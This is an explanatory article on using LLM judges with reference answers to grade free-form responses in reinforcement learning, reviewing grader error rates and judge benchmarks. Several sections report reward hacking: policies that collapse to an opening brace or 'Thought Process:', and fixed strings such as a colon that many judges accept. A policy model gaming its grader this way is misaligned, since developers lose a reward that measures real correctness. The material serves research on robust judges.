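# Grading free-form answers against a reference in reinforcement learning

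## Why free-form answers need a judge with a reference answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a question, each response receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Developers use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text, often to improve its reasoning.

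Reinforcement learning requires grading a great many responses. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, each batch had 8,192 responses to grade, eight for each of 1,024 questions. People cannot grade that many, so the grading has to be automatic. In mathematics and programming, a program can often do it by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the code against tests. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026).

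Many questions have right answers that a simple program can't match against a response. An expert can write down why a contract is void or what a symptom indicates, but a correct response may say the same thing in entirely different words. A common solution is to store the expert's answer as a reference answer and have a second language model, the judge, compare the response with it and assign the reward.

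### One question, eight responses

Huang and colleagues reproduce this question from their data: two acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10; what is β? The reference answer is π/4. Suppose the policy writes eight responses. One concludes "π/4", one concludes "45°" (the same angle in degrees), and six are wrong. A perfect grader gives the first two a reward of 1 and the rest 0.

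A reward of 1 means little on its own, since on an easy question every response might earn it. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization) therefore compares each response with the others in its group. The result is the group-relative advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward of the response, m the mean reward of the group and s the group's standard deviation. In the example, m = 2/8 = 0.25 and s = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Some variants, as Gupta and Joshi note, don't divide by s, so the advantages would be +0.75 and −0.25. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns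 nothing from the question.

Graders make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct response that the grader doesn't reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that go unrewarded. Huang and colleagues list "45°" among the correct answers that a rule-based checker, which compares answers by fixed rules, marked as wrong. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader rewards, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it rewards. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found a false positive in a checker that tolerates a relative error of one in ten thousand. That checker accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000.

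The table shows what a single error of either kind does to the advantages in the example.

| Grader's behaviour | "π/4" | "45°" | One wrong response | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Refuses "45°" | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Accepts one wrong response | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The false negative makes the update penalize a correct response as much as the wrong ones, and the false positive makes it reinforce a wrong response as much as the correct ones. If the grader rejected both correct responses, all rewards would be zero and the question would drop out of training.

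Random grading errors mostly weaken the training signal. With a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a correct response earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that such errors mainly slow learning down. But training also changes what the policy writes. If one kind of wrong response reliably passes, each update makes it more frequent, and the false-positive rate measured beforehand no longer holds. This can end in reward hacking, where the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse. In one run by Huang and colleagues, the policy came to answer with only an opening brace, which the judge accepted as correct.

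### What rule-based checkers miss

Rule-based checkers are fast and need little compute, and the answers they accept are almost always right, but they also reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues ran three popular checkers on responses that a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had written to questions from four mathematical training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled which responses were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, was above 99% in eleven of the twelve measurements and 98.8% in the other. Recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, averaged only 86%, which means a false-negative rate of 14%.

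The 86% figure comes from the weakest of the three checkers, which mostly matches strings, so it is a somewhat unfair summary. The other two can parse mathematical notation, and their recall on the same data averages 92% to 93%. But all three did worst on the hardest of the four training sets, where recall fell to between 78% and 88%. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers fields such as physics and finance, recall fell to 35%, 47% and 58%.

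Recall also dropped as the model writing the responses got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to questions that only strong models solve, whose answers tend to be complicated and so harder to verify with rules. If this explanation is right, the false negatives are concentrated on the questions where the policy has the most to gain.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure sounds worse than it is because it is a share of the rejections, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. The two can differ widely. If a policy is nearly always right, the checker has few wrong answers to reject, so most of its rejections could be mistakes even if it rejects very few correct answers.

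Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning and ran the rewrites through four checkers. Every rewrite was correct by construction, so every rejection was a false negative. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the cases. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause a rejection. These are not error rates for training, because real responses don't contain such variants at the rates in her test. But they suggest that a fair part of the problem is careless string handling, which a few lines of code would fix without a judge.

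Better string handling does not help when an answer's form depends on the question or when the answer is written in prose. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of their mathematics exam questions had a single numerical term as the answer, which rules can check. The share was 45.4% for exam questions from many college subjects, including medicine, law and economics. This criterion is strict, since good checkers also handle fractions, sets and many expressions, but better parsing adds little for text. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50%. The checker math-verify scored 85.6% on numerical answers and 51.6% on text answers. Qwen3-32B, an open model prompted to act as a judge, scored 92.6% on text answers.

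Missed rewards also make the trained model worse, though how much depends on the data. When Huang and colleagues had a model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected, the trained policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. A similar arrangement raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. Su and colleagues report a far larger gap on their multi-subject questions. With 100,000 training examples, a policy trained with a rule-based reward scored 16.9%, while one trained with a judge scored 35.0%. I would not take this gap at face value, because the rule only checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the model that graded the final test had also produced the verdicts used to train the judge.

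Two design choices widen the gap between the rule and the judge. The rule only checked whether the response contained the reference answer, and the judge learned from verdicts by the same model that graded the final test. The choice of grader seems to matter much less where answers are mostly numbers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rules and with judges on two datasets, and a strong judge was important only on the dataset whose answers were harder to verify.

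### What the reference changes

A judge that sees only a question and a response must work out whether the response is right. Su and colleagues compare this to finding the first mistake in a solution, which can be as hard as solving the problem. A reference answer reduces the task to deciding whether two answers agree. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o in their instructions, "You do not need to answer the question itself."

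Yan and colleagues measured how much the reference helps by removing it from the prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most of the other eleven models lost between 5 and 19 points. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored about 44% either way. A reference doesn't help a model that can't compare an answer with it, and some comparisons require knowledge, such as recognising that 45° equals π/4.

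Without a reference, a judge may grade against its own guess at the answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found signs of this on HaluEval, a test set that mixes correct answers with fabricated ones. A judge given only the answer flagged 20% of the correct answers as wrong, compared with 54% when it was also given the question. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to use its own unreliable answer as a reference, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

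On the same test set, giving the judge a real reference raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones) from 0.645 to 0.919. A passage containing the relevant facts raised it only to 0.852. Part of the reference's lead arises because the correct answers in this set repeat the reference, which makes them easy to accept. The wrong answers are a fairer test, and the lead on them is small. The judge accepted 11.8% of them with the reference and 15.0% with the passage.

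A reference makes the judge's task easier, but errors in the reference can lead to errors in the reward. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines the ideal judge as one that marks answers by the reference it receives. "Correct" then means "in agreement with the reference", so even an ideal judge will reward wrong responses if the reference is wrong.

### One right answer or many good ones

Grading against a reference assumes that the reference determines the correct answer. References such as "π/4" or a sentence naming the one drug that a patient must avoid do this. The judge then decides whether the response is equivalent to the reference, and that question has a definite answer even when the wording varies widely.

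A good summary or essay may differ from the reference in content as well as in wording. Kumar and colleagues tested how this affects grading by asking a judge to find the sentences that contained errors in news summaries. With neither the article nor a reference, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565, little better than chance. It was 0.552 with only a human-written reference summary, 0.769 with only the article, and 0.618 with both. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences when it had both texts, compared with 31% when it had only the article. This is probably because the reference omitted facts that other good summaries included, which made true sentences look unsupported. The result comes from one collection of summaries and one judge, but the explanation is plausible enough to expect the same problem elsewhere.

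*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with whole reference responses. The judges saw two responses to an open-ended instruction and had to pick the one human annotators preferred. Averaged over 11 judges and five datasets, accuracy rose from 72.3% with a standard prompt to 79.1% with a reference written by GPT-4o and detailed instructions on how to use it. Some of that gain comes from better prompting, because the paper's own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference. Merely adding the reference to an older prompt gave 74.0%.

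The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A judge choosing the better of two responses can use the reference as an example of good work, even if both responses differ from it in legitimate ways. But grading a single response as right or wrong requires separating legitimate differences from errors, and one example doesn't give the judge enough information to do that.

Plenty of training data lies between these cases. In the school mathematics questions of Su and colleagues, reference answers average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in the standard datasets GSM8K and MATH. These longer references often mix reasoning with the answer or address several sub-questions at once. The judge must then decide which parts of the reference a response has to match and which parts show only one way of reaching the answer.

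## How a judge turns a response and a reference into a reward

Suppose the policy ends its response with "45°" and the reference answer is π/4. To compute the reward, a program extracts the answer, inserts it into a prompt next to the reference, runs the judge on that prompt and converts the judge's output into a number. Developers can build each step in several ways, and their choices affect the cost of grading and the errors the judge makes.

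### What the judge reads

A response to a mathematics question consists mostly of working. Huang and colleagues let the policy write up to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) but pass only the extracted final answer to the judge. Su and colleagues instruct the policy to end its reasoning with a line summarizing the answer, and pass that line to the judge. This approach suits prose answers, which a program can't easily extract from a longer text. It also removes the need for an extra reward for putting the answer in a fixed format.

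Giving the judge only a short excerpt of the response reduces the compute needed for grading and makes the comparison simple. But the reasoning no longer counts, so a policy that reaches π/4 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one that derives it correctly. A judge that reads the whole response can catch such errors, which *Reasoning over mathematical objects* lists as an advantage over rule-based checkers. Long responses may not fit into the judge's input, though. The same paper turned off the policy's long "thinking" mode during training so that the judge could read complete responses.

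The excerpt then goes into the grading prompt. Su and colleagues' prompt contains the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer. The judge must output YES if the answer and the reference "match exactly", and NO if they don't or if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Taken literally, "match exactly" would rule out "45°" as an answer when the reference is π/4. Judges evidently read the phrase more loosely, since their verdicts under this prompt mostly agree with human graders' verdicts.

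Some judge prompts leave out the question. Huang and colleagues give only the reference and the extracted answer to judges that weren't trained for grading, to keep them from overthinking. Judges trained for grading also get the question. The question can settle whether two answers are equivalent. For example, "180" matches "3 hours" only if the question asked for minutes. Leaving out the question also affects how often wrong answers pass, which the next section covers.

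### From verdict to number

Su and colleagues' judge outputs its verdict immediately, which is fast and makes the verdict's probability easy to read off. Other judges write out their reasoning first, so they can calculate before deciding. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a judge multiplies 45 by π/180, obtains π/4 and accepts the answer.

Reasoning can also cause a judge to make mistakes on easy cases. Huang and colleagues tested two small judges of equal size on answers to questions from DeepScaleR, a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reasons briefly, accepted 95.1% of the correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which reasons at length, accepted only 77.4%, while the rule-based checker math-verify accepted 93.5%. Among the answers that math-verify had rejected, both judges accepted about half of the correct ones, but the long reasoner made fewer false acceptances,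 with a precision of 70% compared with 58%. Long reasoning seems to help mainly where the comparison is hard.

Su and colleagues consider it an open question how much reasoning a judge needs when it only has to compare two short answers. They tried using reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason, but it did worse than a judge trained to imitate another model's verdicts. Because the two judges also differed in how they were trained, the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

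Huang and colleagues call judges that reason before the verdict generative and judges that output the verdict directly discriminative. Su and colleagues call their judge generative because it is a language model that predicts the next token, but it would be discriminative under Huang and colleagues' definition.

The main argument for discriminative judges is that they are more robust to manipulation. A response can steer the text that a generative judge writes before its verdict, but a discriminative judge writes no such text. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative judge made for grading, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. When they used a generative judge they had fine-tuned themselves, its rewards diverged from the GPT-4o-based ones after about 450 steps. That judge was half the size of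 xVerify and had different training data, so being generative may explain only part of the difference.

Usually, a YES verdict becomes a reward of 1 and anything else becomes 0. Developers can also sample several verdicts and take the majority. Su and colleagues sampled between one and ten verdicts from a 72-billion-parameter judge. The number of verdicts made almost no difference to the judge's agreement with GPT-4o, so they settled on one. Later sections discuss the problems with two alternatives to binary rewards, soft rewards based on the judge's confidence and rewards for overlapping words.

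### Letting the rules decide first

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. Huang and colleagues therefore combine a rule-based checker with a judge. Every response goes to math-verify first and gets a reward of 1 if the rules accept it. Only the rejected responses go to the judge, which can overturn the rejection. This design reduces the number of judge calls and prevents the judge from rejecting correct answers that the rules have already accepted.

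The judge in the researchers' main experiment was the long-reasoning 1.5-billion-parameter model described above, with no special training. It recovers only half of the correct answers that the rules reject, but the rules reject only 6.5% of the correct answers on DeepScaleR. Recovering half of those raises the share of correct answers accepted from 93.5% to about 96.8%, which is also what the researchers measured. The precision of the whole system fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

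Training with the hybrid took 25.7% more time than training with the rules alone, but it raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Almost two thirds of that gain came from AIME24, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 15.3% to 20.4%, and Minerva Math, where it rose from 37.5% to 41.2%. The difference was half a point or less on GSM8K and OlympiadBench. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. They also found that longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap.

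In the hybrid, the judge grades only responses that the rules rejected, so it can add acceptances but cannot correct the rules when they accept a wrong answer. On DeepScaleR, only about 7% of the rejected responses were correct, so even if a judge rarely accepts a wrong answer, a noticeable share of the answers it accepts will be wrong. For the untrained judge, that share was 30%.

The design also depends on rules that accept a large share of the correct answers. They accept few correct answers written in prose, so the judge grades most of those.

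### A small judge that imitates a large one

Running a large judge on every response takes a lot of compute. Su and colleagues tried to train a small model to grade like a large one and tested it on questions from many subjects.

The main source was ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 Chinese college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects. The questions were originally multiple-choice, so the researchers kept only the correct option as the reference answer and had GPT-4o-mini translate everything into English. They set aside 6,000 questions for testing. A second collection contained 773,000 school mathematics questions.

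Removing the answer options makes some questions hard to answer as intended. One of the published examples asks what kind of activity it is when students "bomb" each other with compliments, and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". That may have been the best of four options, but a sensible person could give a different answer without them. This probably contributes to the low scores on the test, where even Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the large model in the study, answered only 22.6% of the questions correctly.

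Su and colleagues trained the small judge on data from a preliminary training run. In that run, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 40,000 questions, with four responses per question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded each response against the reference. This produced 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference, a response and a verdict. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the verdicts. The policy changed as it learned, so its responses varied in quality and formatting, which may make the judge more robust. The 40,000 questions did not appear in the later experiments.

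All of this relies on the large model's verdicts. Su and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The first version of the paper, from 2025, gives a kappa above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the multi-subject questions. The version published at the ACL conference in 2026 gives 0.85 and 0.87. It also compares the large model with human graders on 500 multi-subject responses, where the two agreed 92.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Agreement was weakest in the applied sciences, which include medicine and agriculture, with a kappa of 0.73. These figures all measure the large model's agreement with other graders, not the small judge's.

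Su and colleagues then trained new policies on 30,000 questions with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the test accuracy in percent when all rewards were binary. Before training, the policy scored 15.0% on the multi-subject questions and 43.4% in mathematics.

| Algorithm | Multi-subject: rules | Multi-subject: 72B judge | Multi-subject: 7B judge | Mathematics: rules | Mathematics: 72B judge | Mathematics: 7B judge |
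|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (in mathematics, the variant REINFORCE++) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 27.3 | 57.2 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.5 | 25.0 | 58.9 | 63.9 | 64.8 |

The small judge did about as well as the large one, which is the study's most useful practical result. It beat the rules by 1.8 to 3.1 points on the multi-subject questions and by 4.5 to 5.9 points in mathematics. The 7.0-point lead on the multi-subject questions given in the paper's introduction comes from combining the judge with soft rewards.

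Fine-tuning the judge seems to have been necessary. In runs with soft rewards, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge without fine-tuning led to scores of 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, compared with 31.2% and 30.0% with the fine-tuned judge. Su and colleagues suspect that the original model assigned low probabilities to correct answers even when its verdicts were right. The GRPO result fits this explanation, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so uniformly low values do little harm. Training with GRPO and the original judge reached 27.1%.

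When Su and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the small judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rules, almost back to where the policy had started. The judge probably gave soft rewards in this experiment, because its 30.8% is higher than any binary-reward score in the table, even though those runs used more questions. If so, the 18-point gap at 100,000 questions reflects both the switch from rules to a judge and the switch from binary to soft rewards.

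It is also unclear why more data would make a policy worse, since false negatives normally slow learning without reversing it. The explanation may depend on the rule, which the two versions of the paper describe differently. Su and colleagues first wrote that the rule checked whether the answer contained the reference, but the 2026 version describes an exact match with the final answer. The rule-based training scores that appear in both versions are the same. A policy could satisfy the first rule by listing more and more candidate answers, which would explain the decline, but an exact match would not reward that.

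As the previous section mentioned, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the small judge's teacher, also graded the final tests, and this affects all the scores on the exam questions. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the small judge learns to accept it, the policy learns to write it, and the test counts it as correct. The problem is more direct in the runs that used the large model as the judge, because the same model gave the rewards and graded the tests. Either way, the policy can gain an advantage on the test that a policy trained with rules doesn't get.

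Gains on outside benchmarks are less exposed to this problem, and they are smaller. After training on the multi-subject questions with soft rewards from the small judge, a policy averaged 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% after training with rules. On three general benchmarks, it averaged 34.0%, compared with 31.7% after training with rules. These smaller gains don't prove that the original ones were inflated, because skills learned on exam questions may transfer poorly. But the smaller gains are a better guide to what a developer can expect elsewhere.

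### Measuring a judge before training

The easiest way to compare judges is to give them responses already known to be correct or wrong and count their errors. Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench to do this. They collected questions with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two people labelled each selected response as correct or wrong, and another person resolved disagreements. The final benchmark has 1,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong response, split equally among numeric, expression, multiple-choice and text answers.

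Strong judges score above 90% on this set, so Yan and colleagues also built a harder one. They ran five good judges on about 1.45 million responses and looked for those on which the judges split three to two. Human annotators labelled a selection of these, which left 1,000 responses, 709 of them wrong.

The table gives the accuracy of several graders in percent. The last row is calculated from the composition of the two sets.

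| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| 7B judge of Su and colleagues | 94.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.4 | 62.4 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| math-verify | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0 | 70.9 |

The last row changes how the scores on the hard set should be interpreted. GPT-4o is barely more accurate than a grader that rejects everything, and math-verify beats GPT-4o largely because it rejects so many responses. Accuracy on an unbalanced set is of little use unless wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are reported separately. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is also at a disadvantage because it was one of the five judges whose disagreements were used to select the set.

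Su and colleagues' small judge outscores its teacher on both sets. Because the labels come from people, this is the best evidence that the judge learned to grade and didn't just copy the teacher's quirks.

A second benchmark with a similar name, Principia VerifyBench, covers complex mathematical answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. To build it, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* collected 200 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and kept the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same verdict. o3 was right in 94% of them and math-verify in 6%. Because the benchmark contains only disagreements, in which exactly one grader is right, these figures show which grader to trust in a dispute but not how accurate either is overall.

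General-purpose models did better on this benchmark than models specially trained for grading. Qwen3-4B agreed with the annotators in 92.3% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 95.2%, while the specially trained general-verifier reached 82.7%. General-verifier's main fault was accepting wrong answers. Its precision was the lowest of all the models at 83.1%, while its recall was 93.2%, about as high as that of the best judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* attributes the weakness of the specialised judges mainly to low recall, meaning that they reject too many correct answers, but that doesn't explain general-verifier's result.

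This fault seems to matter a great deal in training. The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with complex mathematical answers. Its average score over several benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 31.8% with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and to 16.3% with math-verify. With general-verifier it fell to 9.5%, even though general-verifier had agreed with people in more than four out of five disputed cases and math-verify in almost none.

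Yet general-verifier helped when Huang and colleagues used it in a hybrid with rules on Skywork-OR1, a mathematics training set with simpler answers. The average score rose from 58.7% with the rules alone to 60.6%. The answers were easier to compare, and the rules had already handled most of the correct ones. Either difference could explain why the judge helped here but did damage in the other case.

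A judge that is more accurate on a static benchmark doesn't necessarily train a better policy, even in the same setting. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small untrained judge on about 20,000 examples. On answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with the improved judge averaged 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the original, because the policy found responses that fooled the improved judge. A static benchmark contains responses written by other models, and a policy in training soon writes different ones.

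### Training the judge on the policy's own responses

One remedy is to train the judge on responses from the policy it will grade. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* calls this on-policy training and tests it with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and the much larger Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy first answered each question in a mathematics set 16 times, and gpt-oss-120b labelled the responses as correct or wrong. The researchers assembled 18,774 examples from these, half correct and half wrong, and used them to train the judge by reinforcement learning. The judge reasoned about each response, gave a score and received a reward of 1 if the score matched the label. The researchers then froze the judge and used it to train the policy on 3,000 questions with answers that rules could not check.

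With reference answers, the policy's average over five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.2%. The average reached 41.2% with an untrained Qwen3-32B as the judge, 37.7% with general-verifier and 35.7% with math-verify. Even with an untrained copy of the small policy as the judge, it reached 40.7%.

This last result shows how much a reference can make up for a weak judge. In the same experiment without references, the policy scored 38.8% when a copy of itself was the judge and 41.9% when the untrained Qwen3-32B was. The larger judge's advantage was about 3 points, compared with only half a point when the judges had references. Training a judge on the policy's responses also required a model that was already capable. When the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter judge the same way without references, the policy's score fell slightly, to 37.8%.

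To test whether the source of the responses mattered, the researchers trained two more 32-billion-parameter judges, one on responses from a Llama model and one on responses from the larger Qwen3-8B. Both got better at grading the kind of responses they were trained on. But the policies trained with these judges reached 41.1% and 40.4%, less than with the untrained judge. When the judge was trained on the policy's own responses, the policy reached 43.4%.

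The comparison supports on-policy training, but it covers only judging without references, so it doesn't show how much the source of the responses matters when the judge has a reference answer. The 1.5-point lead over the untrained judge also comes mostly from one competition, HMMT24, where the scores were 33.3% and 26.7%. On HMMT25, the untrained judge led to the better result.

An experiment by Su and colleagues, which does include references, suggests the same thing. They trained a 7B judge on responses from Qwen2.5-7B, then used it with binary rewards to train a different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B. That model scored only 23.1% in mathematics, compared with 49.3% when trained with rules and 49.7% with the 72B judge. The same 7B judge had improved a Qwen policy on the same kind of questions. A plausible cause is that DeepSeek's responses were unfamiliar to the judge. However, on the multi-subject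 questions, the DeepSeek policy did better with the small judge than with the large one, and worse with either than with rules.

The two methods train the judge on different responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses only responses generated by the policy before training. Su and colleagues use responses collected over the course of an earlier training run, so their judge's training data includes some of what a policy produces later in training. Both judges stay fixed during the run they reward, so the policy can drift towards responses unlike any the judge was trained on.

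## Wrong answers and empty responses that judges accept

Judges produce two kinds of false positives. They accept near-matches, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the reference, and they accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single colon. A judge can be good at rejecting near-matches and still accept a colon, so developers have to test for each separately.

### Answers that are almost right

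The simplest near-match differs from the reference in one number. A VerifyBench question asks how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of, and the reference answer is 12. One response correctly counts six positive and six negative integers but gives 6 as its final answer. In algebra, a wrong constant is easy to overlook. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark for judges is also called *VerifyBench*, print the equations y = 2x + 1 and x = y/2 − 1 side by side. The second would have to end in −1/2 to describe the same line as the first.

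An answer may have the right number but the wrong unit. If the reference is "3 hours", then "3 minutes" is wrong and "180 minutes" is correct, so the judge has to convert units before comparing the answers.

A prose answer can be wrong because it omits one condition. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) reproduces a Korean fire-safety rule that defines a floor as windowless if its openings add up to no more than 1/30 of its area. An opening counts only if, among other conditions, a circle 50 centimetres across fits through it. An answer that leaves out the circle repeats most of the rule, but small windows would then count too, and a floor that legally needs sprinklers could seem exempt.

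An answer can also be true but too general. If the reference is "sodium chloride", "NaCl" is correct, while "a salt" doesn't identify the substance.

When an answer has several parts, judges can easily overlook one that is wrong or missing. The correct answer to one question in VerifyBench-Hard is a list of 19 words in alphabetical order. One response lists 17 of them in the right order but leaves out "cortex" and "foot". At least two of the five judges used to build the set must have accepted this list, because the set contains only responses on which they split three to two.

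### How often near-matches pass

Yan and colleagues break down accuracy on the standard VerifyBench by type of answer. GPT-4o graded 96.9% of responses correctly when the answer was an integer, 87.1% when it consisted of several values and 85.3% when it was a text to be compared by meaning. The errors include both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. Since every question comes with one correct and one wrong response, the false-positive rate is at most about 6% for integers, 26% for several values and 29% for texts. The true rates are probably well below these limits, because Yan and colleagues found many refusals of correct answers among the responses that judges most often misgraded. Some were refused because the values came in a different order or an expression was not simplified.

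VerifyBench-Hard comes closer to testing near-matches, although judges can also disagree about a response for other reasons. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of judges on it and reports both accuracy and macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and on wrong responses. Since 291 of the responses are correct and 709 are wrong, both error rates can be calculated from these two scores. The table gives the calculated rates in percent.

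| Grader | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses refused |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 2 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 44 |
| OpenAI o1 | 4 | 30 |
| 7B judge of Su and colleagues | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13 | 44 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 19 | 32 |
| general-verifier | 56 | 35 |

The strongest judges accept very few of these wrong answers, even though the set consists of hard cases. Their main error is rejecting correct answers. General-verifier is an exception. It accepts 56% of the wrong answers, which is consistent with the damage it did when it supplied the reward for questions with complex mathematical answers.

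These rates depend on the prompt as well as the judge. On the same responses, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.3% with Zhao and colleagues' prompt but 72.6% with the one Yan and colleagues used. Some of the counted errors may also be mistakes in the labels. In an example from the standard set, Yan and colleagues count the judge as wrong for accepting √((3 + √5)/2) as a lower bound where the reference had (1 + √5)/2, but the two expressions are equal.

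### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem of empty responses when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection that covers many subjects, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the policy moved unusually far from where it started.

On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy replied only "Thought Process:" in 94.3% of cases and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3.0%. The remaining responses were variations on the same opening. The policy no longer answered any questions, yet the judge, which was given the reference answer each time, marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

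To measure how common this was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten fixed strings as responses to every question in five test sets. The strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the two openings above, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted a string, averaged over the ten strings, and the highest rate for any single string on any set. Multi-subject is Su and colleagues' set of exam questions, NaturalReasoning contains open-domain questions, and the other three sets are mathematical.

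| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
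| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| general-verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| 7B judge of Su and colleagues | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

General-verifier rejected most of the strings almost every time, but it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH questions and "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME questions. A policy needs only one string that the judge accepts, so the last column is more relevant to training than the averages.

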